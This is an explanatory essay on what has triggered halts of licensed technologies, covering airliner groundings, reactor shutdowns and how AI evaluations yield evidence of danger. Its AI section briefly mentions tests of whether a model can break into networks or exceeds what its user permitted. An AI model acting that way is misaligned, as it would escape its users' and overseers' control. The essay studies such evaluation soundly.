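# Observable failures and latent hazards as grounds for halting a licensed technology, from aircraft and reactors to AI

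## What separates an observable failure from a latent hazard?

Governments license technologies that can hurt many people at once, such as airliners and nuclear reactors, and keep the power to halt them. A halt is any stop to the use, sale, release or development of a technology, whether a government orders it or the maker chooses it. Its trigger is the event or evidence behind the decision. Some triggers are accidents that anyone can follow on the news. Others are measurements, calculations or test results that only specialists can interpret. These matter a great deal for artificial intelligence (AI), where much of the evidence of danger comes from tests that developers run on their own models.

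On 13 March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred US airlines from flying the Boeing 737 MAX and barred everyone else from flying it in US territory. Its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), was based on two crashes. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa three days before the order, killing all 157 aboard.

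Five years earlier, in March 2014, the Belgian utility Electrabel had shut two nuclear reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, because of laboratory results rather than an accident. Belgium's nuclear regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), gave the history in *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015). The most troubling result came from a piece of steel that had never been part of either reactor. It was taken from a rejected steam generator and contained the same kind of flaw as the reactors' pressure vessels, the thick steel tanks that hold the nuclear fuel. Radiation made it more brittle than experts had predicted. FANC eventually judged the sample an outlier and let both reactors run again in November 2015, about twenty months after the shutdown.

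### The two terms

An observable failure is an event in which outsiders can see that something went wrong, such as a crash, a leak, a fire or a break-in. A latent hazard is a condition that could cause harm but has not yet done so, and that people know about only through inspection, analysis or testing. A near miss counts as an observable failure because something visibly went wrong, even though it did not cause the serious harm it could have. Evidence of a hazard that only the maker holds is an internal finding.

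Official definitions draw the line elsewhere, and they differ from one another. In *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential harm. A serious hazard is one that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster, according to *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, from the British trade association techUK. The working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and the paper notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. A safety glossary from the US National Academies uses "incident" for a near miss or malfunction without accident-level consequences.

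If an AI system sends a dangerous command to a power station and an operator cancels it in time, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definition but an incident under the 2025 paper's definition or the National Academies' glossary. These definitions are all based on actual or potential harm, not on who can see the evidence.

### Harm, visibility and risk

The contrast between a crash and a test result mixes three separate questions: whether anyone has been harmed, whether outsiders can see the evidence, and how likely and how large future harm would be. US aviation rules call the answer to the third question risk. The eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the current federal text, defines a hazard as a condition or object that "could foreseeably cause or contribute to" an incident or accident, and risk as "the composite of predicted severity and likelihood" of the hazard's effect. Under this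 definition, past harm is evidence about risk but not part of it.

A problem's visibility, the harm it has done and the danger it still poses can easily differ, as a few invented cases show. If a strip of cabin trim works loose on an airliner, passengers can film it rattling, but it endangers no one. If an engineer at the manufacturer discovers that a batch of tail bolts has half the intended strength, the danger is grave, even though no passenger could notice the fault and every aircraft with those bolts has landed safely so far. A crash can leave little risk behind it. If a ground crew makes a one-time mistake and puts the wrong fuel into one aircraft, everyone on board may die while the rest of the fleet stays as safe as it was. Harm can also go unseen, as when a slow chemical leak causes a handful of extra cancers in a large city and doctors cannot tell them from the ordinary ones.

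A grave hazard like the weak bolts can also stay latent for months. Suppose 1,000 aircraft have them, each aircraft flies four times a day, and each flight carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing the tail. The fleet makes 1.46 million flights a year, so one should expect about one and a half crashes a year. Yet the chance of no crash in the first 90 days is 0.999999 raised to the power of 360,000, or roughly 70%, so a regulator who looked only at the accident record at that point would most likely find no crashes.

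A latent hazard has not yet caused harm, and outsiders cannot see it for themselves. It may be minor or severe. Many latent hazards are trivial, and a regulator who halted a technology over every one of them would never let any technology operate.

### A ladder of evidence

One can rank triggers by how much people must infer to get from the evidence in hand to a prediction of future harm.

| Evidence | What people have in hand | What they still have to infer |
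|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Victims and wreckage | That the same cause will strike again |
| Near miss | An event that went wrong without serious harm | That only luck prevented the harm |
| Physical defect found on inspection | A crack, a corroded pipe, a missing part | That the defect will grow or give way in use |
| Error found in a safety calculation | A mistake on paper that others can check | That the machine lacks the strength or margin it needs |
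| Test result | The behaviour of a sample or system under test | That the real thing will behave the same way in use |
| Theoretical argument | A chain of reasoning about what could happen | That the mechanism exists and matters in practice |

Even after a fatal crash, regulators may have to infer the cause. Three days after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA did not claim to know what had caused it. The agency cited evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking data that together showed "some similarities" between the two accidents, enough to investigate "the possibility of a shared cause". Because the accidents had killed 346 people, the FAA treated that possibility as sufficient grounds to halt flights.

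The Belgian reactors provide examples further removed from an observable failure. The first was a physical defect. Ultrasonic inspections in 2012 found large numbers of flaws in the steel of both vessels, and the reactors stayed shut until mid-2013 while Electrabel argued its case. The brittle sample of 2014 was a test result. The claim that hydrogen could make the flaws grow while the reactors ran was a theoretical argument, which FANC ruled out after having a group of scientists examine it. In a hypothetical example of a calculation error, engineers find that a colleague entered the wrong weight for a crane above a reactor. The building has not changed, but they no longer have proof that the beams will hold.

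The ladder ranks dangers by how hard they are to demonstrate to others, not by how severe they are. A danger supported only by theoretical argument could kill far more people than any single crash. The ranking is also approximate. An engineer may learn more from repeated tests on the actual machine than from one ambiguous near miss, though the near miss will usually be easier to explain to a legislator.

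### Reason's active failures and latent conditions

The word "latent" has an older use in accident research, which the psychologist James Reason made famous. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compared the defences of a complex system to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures are each a slice, with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

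Reason attributed the holes in a system's defences to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, lapses, mistakes and breaches of procedure, and they usually affect the defences only briefly. His example is Chernobyl, where operators broke plant rules and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions, which he called "resident pathogens", come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. They include understaffing, alarms that nobody trusts and construction faults, and can lie dormant for years until they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. Reason argued that people can rarely foresee the exact form of an active failure but can find and repair latent conditions before an accident.

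That last point carries over to latent hazards, but they differ from Reason's latent conditions. Reason was explaining accidents, and he sorted causes by where they arise and how long they last. A latent condition in his sense need not be secret; every nurse on a ward may know that it is short of staff. A latent hazard, as defined above, is one that outsiders cannot see without inspection, analysis or testing. It need not come from a management decision, and it can cause harm without anyone slipping. Examples are steel made brittle by radiation and a dangerous ability that an AI model picks up in training without anyone intending it. Active failures also differ from observable failures. A technician's slip that a second technician silently corrects is an active failure, but no outsider observes it.

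The FAA's use of "latent" is closer. Its aircraft design rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), describes latent failures as those "not detected or annunciated when they occur". For example, a backup valve might seize without setting off a warning light, and the crew would learn of it when the main valve failed too. The rule requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of catastrophe from such pairs of failures. The FAA justified the rule partly by citing past accidents and incidents.

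### Licences and kinds of halt

A licence is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, on conditions that the holder has to keep meeting. In US aviation, separate certificates cover the design of an aircraft type, its production, and the airline's operations. Suspending a licence removes the permission temporarily, while revoking it ends the permission, so the former holder has to apply again.

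Suspending or revoking a licence normally takes a while. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, a US agency must first give the licensee written notice of the facts and a chance to comply with the law. The Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases where public health, interest or safety "requires otherwise", which the provision does not define. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses radioactive material in the United States, does not need an accident to act. It may revoke, suspend or modify a licence if a report or inspection reveals conditions that would have justified refusing the licence in the first place.

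An emergency order works faster because it takes effect before any hearing. The FAA can issue one once its head determines that an emergency in air safety requires immediate action. Airlines had 60 days to challenge the 737 MAX order in a federal appeals court, but their aircraft stayed on the ground in the meantime. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but could not take off again. The order banned flights and left certificates in place, although an airline that defied it risked losing its own certificate. In late 2020, an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, replaced the emergency order for the existing US fleet. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), the directive required corrective action on each aircraft before it flew again.

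A voluntary stop is the maker's or operator's own decision. Electrabel, "as a safety precaution", brought forward maintenance outages planned for April and May 2014, World Nuclear News reported in *Test anomalies trigger early outages at Belgian units*. Makers may also recommend a stop without conceding that anything is wrong. Boeing recommended suspending the 737 MAX worldwide out of "an abundance of caution" while maintaining its confidence in the aircraft, the trade site AVweb reported in *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. Many other countries had already grounded it by then.

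Who can end the halt matters most in practice. Electrabel closed its reactors on its own initiative but needed FANC's authorisation to restart them, and the outage it had expected to last six weeks continued until the regulator was satisfied. A company that stops without a regulator overseeing it can restart whenever it likes. If a technology has no licence to suspend or revoke, a government can only issue the orders that other laws allow.

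### What an AI evaluation measures

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers start with a question, such as whether a model can break into a computer network without human help. They design tasks with clear criteria for success, give the model instructions and tools such as a web browser, and run each task many times. They then compare the model's success rate with a level they regard as dangerous. Some evaluations test ability, and for these the testers try to get the best performance they can from the model. Others test tendency, such as whether a model doing an ordinary job goes beyond what its user has permitted.

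The result is a statement such as "with these instructions and these tools, the model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts", and a different prompt or better tools may change the number. Even if a model fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean almost 30,000 successes in a million real attempts. Successes can mislead too, because a practice network with planted weak spots may be much easier to break into than a defended one, or because the model saw the solution during training.

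Finding a crack in steel takes some interpretation. When inspectors returned to the Belgian reactor vessels in 2014, they reported far more flaws than in 2012, mainly because they had lowered the detection threshold and used a more sensitive probe. But the flaws were in the steel both times. Engineers could compare the two inspections at the same settings, and FANC, the Belgian nuclear regulator, found no evidence that the cracks had grown. An AI model's dangerous behaviour has no comparable location. The model is a file of billions of numbers, and specialists cannot yet reliably tell from those numbers alone whether it will help someone carry out an attack, so they have to run it and observe what it does.

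AI testers can test the same model the public will use, as often as they like. This is an advantage over Electrabel, which had to rely on a stand-in because it could not break its own pressure vessel to find out how brittle it was. Outsiders can test the model only if the developer publishes it or gives them access. Otherwise they have to take the developer's word for the result, which remains an internal finding.

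## What has it taken to ground an airliner?

Airliners offer one of the longest records of regulators deciding whether to halt a technology on incomplete evidence, and investigators have published much of what engineers and officials knew at the time. The eight cases here run from 1954 to 2025. In two cases, someone had predicted further disasters in writing, but the prediction stayed inside a company or agency and the aircraft kept flying. In two others, regulators acted before anyone died.

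### The Comet and the Electra

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in passenger service. On 10 January 1954, a Comet of British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) broke up and fell into the sea off Elba, Italy, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC took its Comets out of service. Nobody knew the cause, so engineers modified the areas where they believed the failure had begun, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. BOAC resumed passenger flights on 23 March, according to the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1954*. On 8 April, another Comet, climbing out of Rome for Cairo, broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard.

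The British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness the next day, although it still did not know why either aircraft had failed. The Naples wreck lay under 520 fathoms (about 950 metres) of water, and a minister told the House of Commons that salvage was impossible (Hansard, 1954). He said the government had first taken advice from the Air Registration Board and the Air Safety Board and had talked to BOAC's chairman. Since January, however, a second Comet had broken up in similar circumstances, and it had done so after the modifications, so the engineers had evidently not removed the danger.

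A public inquiry traced the Elba crash to metal fatigue in the pressure cabin (Hansard, 1955). Each flight had stretched the cabin's skin a little until it cracked. The Naples crash led to the halt, but the court of inquiry was "unable to form a definite opinion" on it for lack of wreckage. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYY, Thursday 8 April 1954* reproduces the court's finding. The government had therefore acted on a resemblance between the two crashes, and even a full inquiry could not prove that they had the same cause.

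The warning may also have predated the Elba crash. *Flight* magazine's *DH Comet Situation* (May 1954) counted three unexplained Comet accidents. One was presumably the loss of a Comet in a storm near Calcutta in 1953.

In the United States, the Lockheed Electra, a turboprop airliner, went through a similar sequence with a different outcome. On 29 September 1959, an Electra broke up in flight near Buffalo, Texas, killing all 34 aboard, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Braniff Airways, Inc., Lockheed Electra, N 9705C* (1961). On 17 March 1960, another lost its right wing near Cannelton, Indiana, and all 63 aboard died, according to the Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US* (1961).

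The Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called, let the Electra keep flying but at lower speeds. Three days after the Indiana crash, it cut the top cruising speed from 373 to 316 miles per hour. From 25 March the limit was 259, and airlines had to carry out tests and inspections. These figures come from a copy of the agency's chronology on the website aiREFORM. The World Airline Historical Society's *The Electra Enigma* says the agency lowered the limit again because investigators of the Indiana crash reminded it that the Texas aircraft had been flying at the first limit when it broke up. The society calls the restriction arbitrary and says it was meant to restore public confidence. A contemporary press report, Papers Past's *New Restrictions On Electra Airliners*, also described the second cut as a move to reassure the public.

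The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated accidents, thought a speed limit was not enough. On 12 April it recommended grounding every Electra, but the agency's head, Elwood Quesada, declined. The Board did not make its advice public until 25 April. On the same day the agency announced that inspectors had checked every Electra in US domestic service and found them all safe, according to Papers Past's *Electras in America*.

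That reassurance was weaker than it sounded, because the flaw was in the design and every Electra shared it. If an engine mount lost stiffness, the propeller could start to wobble, and at high speed the wobble could shake the wing until it tore off. The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* describes this as wing flutter set off by a propeller "whirl mode". Quesada lifted the speed limit nearly a year after imposing it. By then Lockheed had strengthened the mounts and wings, and its test pilots had flown the aircraft with one mount deliberately weakened, Time reported.

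Quesada's choice worked, in that no Electra lost a wing to flutter under the speed limit. But he made it before anyone had established the cause. If the wings had been failing for a reason unrelated to speed, slower flight would not have helped. The grounding that the Board wanted would have protected passengers whatever the cause, though it would have cost the airlines far more. The World Airline Historical Society describes the prospect of grounding the whole fleet as an economic disaster.

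### The DC-10's cargo door

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened at about 12,000 feet near Windsor, Ontario, shortly after the aircraft left Detroit. The hold lost its pressure at once, and the compressed air still in the cabin above pushed part of the cabin floor down into the hold. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes the sequence. Cables from the cockpit to the tail ran through the floor structure, so a worse collapse could have left the pilots unable to control the aircraft. They kept enough control to land, and nobody died.

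After this near miss, investigators knew which part had failed and how an open cargo door could threaten the whole aircraft. The NTSB can recommend changes but not order them. On 6 July it sent *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) to the FAA's head, John Shaffer. The FAA could have answered with an airworthiness directive.

Shaffer instead made what people later called a gentleman's agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* says he made it with Jackson McGowen, who headed the company's aircraft division. The company would fix the door through service bulletins, a manufacturer's instructions to owners that lack the force of law. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article on engineering ethics, attributes the agreement to the FAA's double duty to police and promote aviation. By this account, a public directive would have drawn attention to the fault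 and helped McDonnell Douglas's rival Lockheed.

A McDonnell Douglas bulletin dated 19 June added inspection ports and warning placards to the doors. The company's *Service Bulletin 52-37* (1972), issued on 3 July, gave owners instructions for modifying and adjusting the door mechanism.

Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage and doors. On 27 June 1972 he sent a memorandum about the cargo door to J. B. Hurt, who managed Convair's work on the DC-10. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, Applegate thought the basic safety of the door had been getting steadily worse, and he feared that McDonnell Douglas was setting Convair up to take the blame. He wrote that cargo doors would inevitably come open over the following 20 years, and "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane", as MiGFlug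 quotes him.

Applegate's prediction was a theoretical argument, but most of its steps had already happened at Windsor, where the door opened, the floor gave way, and the plane avoided a crash only because the damage was limited. The memorandum stayed inside Convair. A crash would have exposed the company to expensive claims, which gave managers a reason to treat the memorandum as a dispute about liability as well as a safety warning.

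On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door shortly after leaving Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. Three days later the FAA telegraphed operators a binding directive to modify the doors immediately under three McDonnell Douglas bulletins, all from mid-1972, according to the NTSB (1974). One was dated 30 May, before the Windsor flight. The FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1975), an amended version of a later directive, required the door repairs "prior to further flight", so any unmodified aircraft had to stay on the ground.

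By the time of the Paris crash in 1974, the FAA had had an explanation for the failure and a repair for about 21 months. The crash made it more willing to require the repair and to check that airlines had done it. The NTSB noted in its 1974 letter that FAA inspectors were now checking the DC-10 fleet to see whether all carriers were complying in full.

A different fault grounded the whole type in 1979. On 25 May an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing while taking off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people, two of them on the ground. The FAA first ordered inspections. When inspectors found damaged pylons on other DC-10s, the agency suspended the type certificate, its approval of the design, on 6 June, twelve days after the crash.

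### The forecast for the 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes had a common cause, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight unless the pilots recognised the problem and switched off the motor that moved the tail surface.

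The FAA did not ground the MAX after the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, FlightGlobal reported. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority, FAA staff then estimated that the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over its life if Boeing never corrected the software. Staff prepared the estimate on 3 December and presented it to a review board in Seattle on 11 December.

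Anyone who understands how regulators produce such a figure can see how much it depends on its inputs. In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected crashes = flights over the fleet's life × chance per flight of the fault × chance that the crew fails to recover

The FAA then estimated deaths by multiplying the number of crashes by the number of people aboard each aircraft and adding 5% for people on the ground. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a life of 30 years, and a one-in-100 chance that a crew would respond wrongly.

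If one crew in 100 failed to handle the fault, 15 crashes imply that crews would face it about 1,500 times. If five in 100 failed, the same 1,500 occasions would produce 75 crashes. The accuracy of the forecast therefore depended on a guess about how pilots would behave in a few frightening seconds.

The FAA assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would comply with its directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance expected pilots to recognise and react to this kind of failure in four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing mentioned the 10-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015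 and 2018 but could find no record of having told the FAA.

The total of 15 crashes assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years with the software uncorrected, but FAA officials expected Boeing to deliver a correction by July 2019. Spread over that much flying, 15 crashes come to about one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Some 390 aircraft flying for eight months would add up to about 260 such years, which gives a roughly 3% chance of a crash before the correction. The chance might be twice as high if new aircraft joined the fleet gradually, because the 15 crashes would then be spread over fewer years of flying. This is still a high risk for an airliner, though much less dramatic than the total.

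The Lion Air crash had already given reason to doubt that rate. About 240 MAX aircraft were in service at the time, and the type had held its US certificate for less than 20 months. At one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, a fleet that small and new had at most about a 4% chance of having lost an aircraft by then. The FAA could reply that the old rate no longer applied because the November directive had since told crews what to do, but that reply again depended on the pilots.

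Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended this reliance in an interview with committee staff. When they asked whether the agency had decided the software changes could wait, he answered, "Yes, we did", and he described pilots as part of the system. On 14 February 2019 he told two senior members of the House that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". He told the staff that he did not know the details of the December analysis. The committee could not establish which senior FAA leaders had known of it.

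Officials also had little in the rules to act on. In December 2018 Boeing presented the FAA with a review that listed several failures its engineers had never fully analysed and concluded that none broke a regulation. A draft review by the FAA's own Boeing office, dated 8 February 2019, likewise found no violation. An aircraft could evidently meet the certification rules and still be unsafe, so an official who looked only for violations would have found no reason to ground it. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes.

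The FAA's later explanations were somewhat inconsistent. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, testified in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the forecast. In written answers, he later said that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. He also argued that the agency had thought its emergency directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported. The committee's report is political and often harsh, but these inconsistencies come from the FAA's own testimony and written answers.

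Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The next day the FAA told foreign regulators that the MAX could keep flying, because the investigation had only begun and the agency had no data from which to draw conclusions. By 12 March China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

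On the morning of 13 March Boeing asked for an urgent call. It overlaid the flight paths of the Ethiopian and Lion Air aircraft, and the two matched closely. It also reported that searchers had found a part from the wing flaps in the retracted position, which mattered because MCAS works only when the flaps are up. Bahrami told the committee that he went straight to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA announced the halt at 3 p.m.

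The December forecast did not change in those three days, and nobody at the FAA cited it as the reason for the order. After the second crash, the agency looked for a link, and the matching flight paths and the flap part persuaded it that one existed. Foreign regulators halted flights earlier and with less data, so a more cautious regulator could have done the same on the evidence available on 12 March. Boeing supplied the FAA with the decisive evidence, so it still influenced when the halt began.

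### Halts before anyone died

Each Boeing 787 carried two large lithium-ion batteries, a fairly new type on airliners. On 7 January 2013 a battery on one 787 caught fire on the ground in Boston, and on 16 January a battery on another failed in flight in Japan. The FAA halted US 787 flights that day. Its directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), cited battery failures that had released flammable fluid, heat and smoke.

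Operators had to show the FAA that the batteries were safe before flying again, according to a statement that NYCAviation published. This reversed the usual burden of proof. After the Lion Air crash, officials wanted proof of danger before they would ground the MAX. A columnist at AIN agreed that the halt was prudent but objected that the order named no repair or inspection that an airline could carry out. The order required a battery modification "or other actions" by a method that the FAA would approve, and no approved method existed. In April the FAA replaced it with an order that specified a new battery installation.

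The halt was relatively cheap for American airlines. United, the only US operator, had six 787s, according to Scientific American's *Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Could Turn Boeing Dreamliner into a Nightmare*. All Nippon Airways had already parked its 17 and Japan Airlines its seven. Two similar hardware failures had occurred within nine days, and no one could blame them on the pilots.

The 2025 Airbus case began with a single flight on 30 October, when an A320 briefly lowered its nose without a command from the crew. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after a few seconds. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) identifies the flight as a JetBlue service from Cancún to Newark. Airbus traced the likely fault to a flight-control computer called the ELAC and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt the data it used. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls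 around 6,000 A320s* (2025), about 6,000 aircraft carried the affected equipment.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) on 28 November, giving airlines until the end of the following day to install a computer without the fault. The FAA issued its own order the same day (FAA, 2026). Only aircraft without a sound computer had to stay on the ground after the deadline, so the types as a whole kept flying. For many newer aircraft, the correction reversed a recent software update and took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). EASA proposed a replacement order in *PAD 26-050* (2026), and its later *AD 2026-0134* (2026) again specifies which versions of the computer count as serviceable.

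Of the cases here, this one came closest to a halt over a latent hazard. The dive was visible, but it was a minor upset on its own, and most people would have struggled to see it as a threat to thousands of aircraft. Regulators acted on the manufacturer's explanation of what could happen on another flight. They had advantages that Applegate and the FAA's analysts lacked: Airbus was making the case against its own product, a list of part numbers showed which aircraft were affected, and a cheap correction already existed. However, the DC-10 also had a known correction in 1972, so having one did not guarantee a binding order.

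### The MD-11 and a single crash

On 4 November 2025 the left engine and pylon came off a UPS MD-11 cargo jet as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed 14 people, FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection* reported a few days later. McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11 from the DC-10, and a DC-10 lost the same parts at Chicago in 1979. UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s before the government acted, according to OPB's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (2025). On 8 November the FAA grounded every MD-11 under its authority, saying the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop" in others of the type, which is also the legal test for an airworthiness directive.

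Investigators had not yet established why the pylon failed. A week after the first order, the FAA extended it to the MD-10 and several DC-10 variants because their engine attachments were similar. AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* reported that the agency called this an interim measure and required each aircraft to pass an FAA-approved inspection before it could fly again.

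The FAA stopped a type after one crash with no established cause, which it had refused to do after the Lion Air crash. The wreckage helps explain the difference, since an engine lying beside a runway plainly means that metal has failed, and nobody could expect a crew to make up for that. The fleet was also small and flew no passengers. According to ch-aviation, FedEx owned 58 of the aircraft, UPS owned 26 and Western Global owned a few.

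In a letter of 24 April, Representative Morgan McGarvey (2026) of Kentucky urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently, because the existing orders allowed aircraft to return to service once they passed inspection.

### The cases compared

In this table, the first warning is the earliest event the regulator knew about. The delay runs from that event to the halt or, for the Electra, to the first speed limit. The deaths include those in the first-warning event.

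| Case | First warning | What triggered the decision | Deaths before the decision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | Elba crash | Deaths: a second, similar crash | 56 | 89 days |
| Electra, 1960 (speed limit only) | Texas crash | Deaths: a second, similar crash | 97 | 173 days |
| DC-10 door, 1974 | Door opened near Windsor | Deaths: the Paris crash | 346 | About 21 months |
| DC-10 pylon, 1979 | Chicago crash | Deaths, then physical defects found on inspection | 273 | 12 days |
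| 737 MAX, 2019 | Lion Air crash | Deaths: a second crash, with matching flight data | 346 | 135 days |
| 787 battery, 2013 | Boston battery fire | Near miss: a second battery failure | 0 | 9 days |
| A320 family, 2025 | Uncommanded dive | Near miss, with an analysis by the manufacturer | 0 | 29 days |
| MD-11, 2025 | Louisville crash | Deaths: a single crash | 14 | 4 days |

Every decision followed an observable failure, although the DC-10 and the MAX each had an earlier warning from a test, a calculation or a theoretical argument. The number of deaths does not predict the delay. Regulators took nine days to act over two battery failures that killed nobody and 135 days to act over the MAX. They moved faster when the fault was plainly in the hardware and slower when they could call the event a single mishap or expect the crew to cope. In three cases, a second, similar crash came before the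 decision, which suggests that repetition persuaded officials more than the severity of the first accident.

These cases were chosen because they are famous and well documented. They leave out the directives regulators issue over cracks and worn parts that passengers never hear about, so the table cannot show how often a regulator has halted an aircraft over a latent hazard.

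## When have regulators stopped a licensed technology before an accident?

Every halt in the aviation cases followed a visible failure, but nuclear regulators have several times stopped reactors that had no failure visible to outsiders.

### Five reactors and a faulty computer program

On 13 March 1979 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ordered the owners of five reactors to shut them down within 48 hours. The reactors were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Surry 2 was already off for repairs. No pipe had broken at any of them, but five days earlier the agency had learned that the engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a faulty computer program to check whether the plants' pipes could survive an earthquake.

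An earthquake shakes a pipe both sideways and up and down, and each motion puts a load on the pipe's supports. The program calculated the two loads separately and then added them with their signs, so opposite loads offset each other. If horizontal shaking put a load of 50 on a support and vertical shaking a load of −40, the program would give a total of 10. But the calculation did not include when each load would peak, so there was no basis for assuming that the peaks would offset each other. In the orders, Denton (1979), who directed the NRC's reactor office, accepted two other methods. Engineers could ignore the signs, which gives 90 in this example, or take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 64.

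The error surfaced in 1978, when Stone & Webster was reanalysing safety pipes at Beaver Valley for an unrelated modification and a newer program predicted much higher stresses than the old one. In October the plant's owner, Duquesne Light, reported a mistake to the NRC but attributed it to hand calculations. In December it maintained that the old program was acceptable. An NRC inspector kept asking why the two programs disagreed, and in January 1979 he sent the question to headquarters. NRC staff still expected at the 8 March meeting to find that someone had entered the wrong data, according to the chronology in the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*.

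Duquesne Light stopped Beaver Valley the next day, and NRC engineers spent the weekend at Stone & Webster's offices in Boston. The NRC (1979) told Representative Paul Trible that they found an earthquake could both overload pipes whose failure would drain the reactor's cooling water and disable the systems meant to replace that water. This worried the staff more than the size of any one error, because the plants' safety depended on the pipes and the backup systems not failing together.

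Denton told reporters that the shutdowns would probably last a month or more and might cause local power shortages. He also said that the law did not allow the agency to consider the economic effects of its safety decisions, according to *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press story in the Fort Myers News-Press. The shutdowns came when the revolution in Iran had disrupted oil supplies, and three of the four sites needed oil-fired electricity to replace their own. By the utilities' figures, which the NRC passed to Senator Hart, replacing the power from the four reactors that had been running cost about $1.3 million a day.

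Some people welcomed the order. Time's *Five Eastern nuclear plants are turned off for safety checks* described it as reassuring and contrasted it with *The China Syndrome*, a new film in which a power company outwits its regulator. Others thought the order absurd. A couple wrote to President Jimmy Carter that an earthquake strong enough to damage the plants would kill far more people in collapsing buildings, and asked whether the government would also halt all driving until the highways were safe. The NRC (1979) replied that it had to prevent serious contamination whatever other damage an earthquake caused.

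Witnesses for Stone & Webster told Congress that milder measures would have been enough. They proposed running the reactors at lower power, keeping an earthquake watch, or adding staff. The NRC (1979) answered in a letter to Representative John Dingell that lower power would leave the pressure and temperature in the pipes unchanged, that nobody could forecast an earthquake accurately, and that more staff would not make the pipes stronger.

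The critics had a stronger case when they asked whether the danger justified the cost. Kenneke (1979) reported in a memorandum to the commissioners, *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, that neither the agency's staff nor the utilities were weighing the danger against the cost. Denton had put the chance of an earthquake beyond the design level at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 per year at each site. Over five months at four sites, that comes to between one in 600 and one in 6,000. These figures are only a rough guide to the danger, because some pipes might have failed in a weaker and likelier earthquake, and others would have survived a stronger one.

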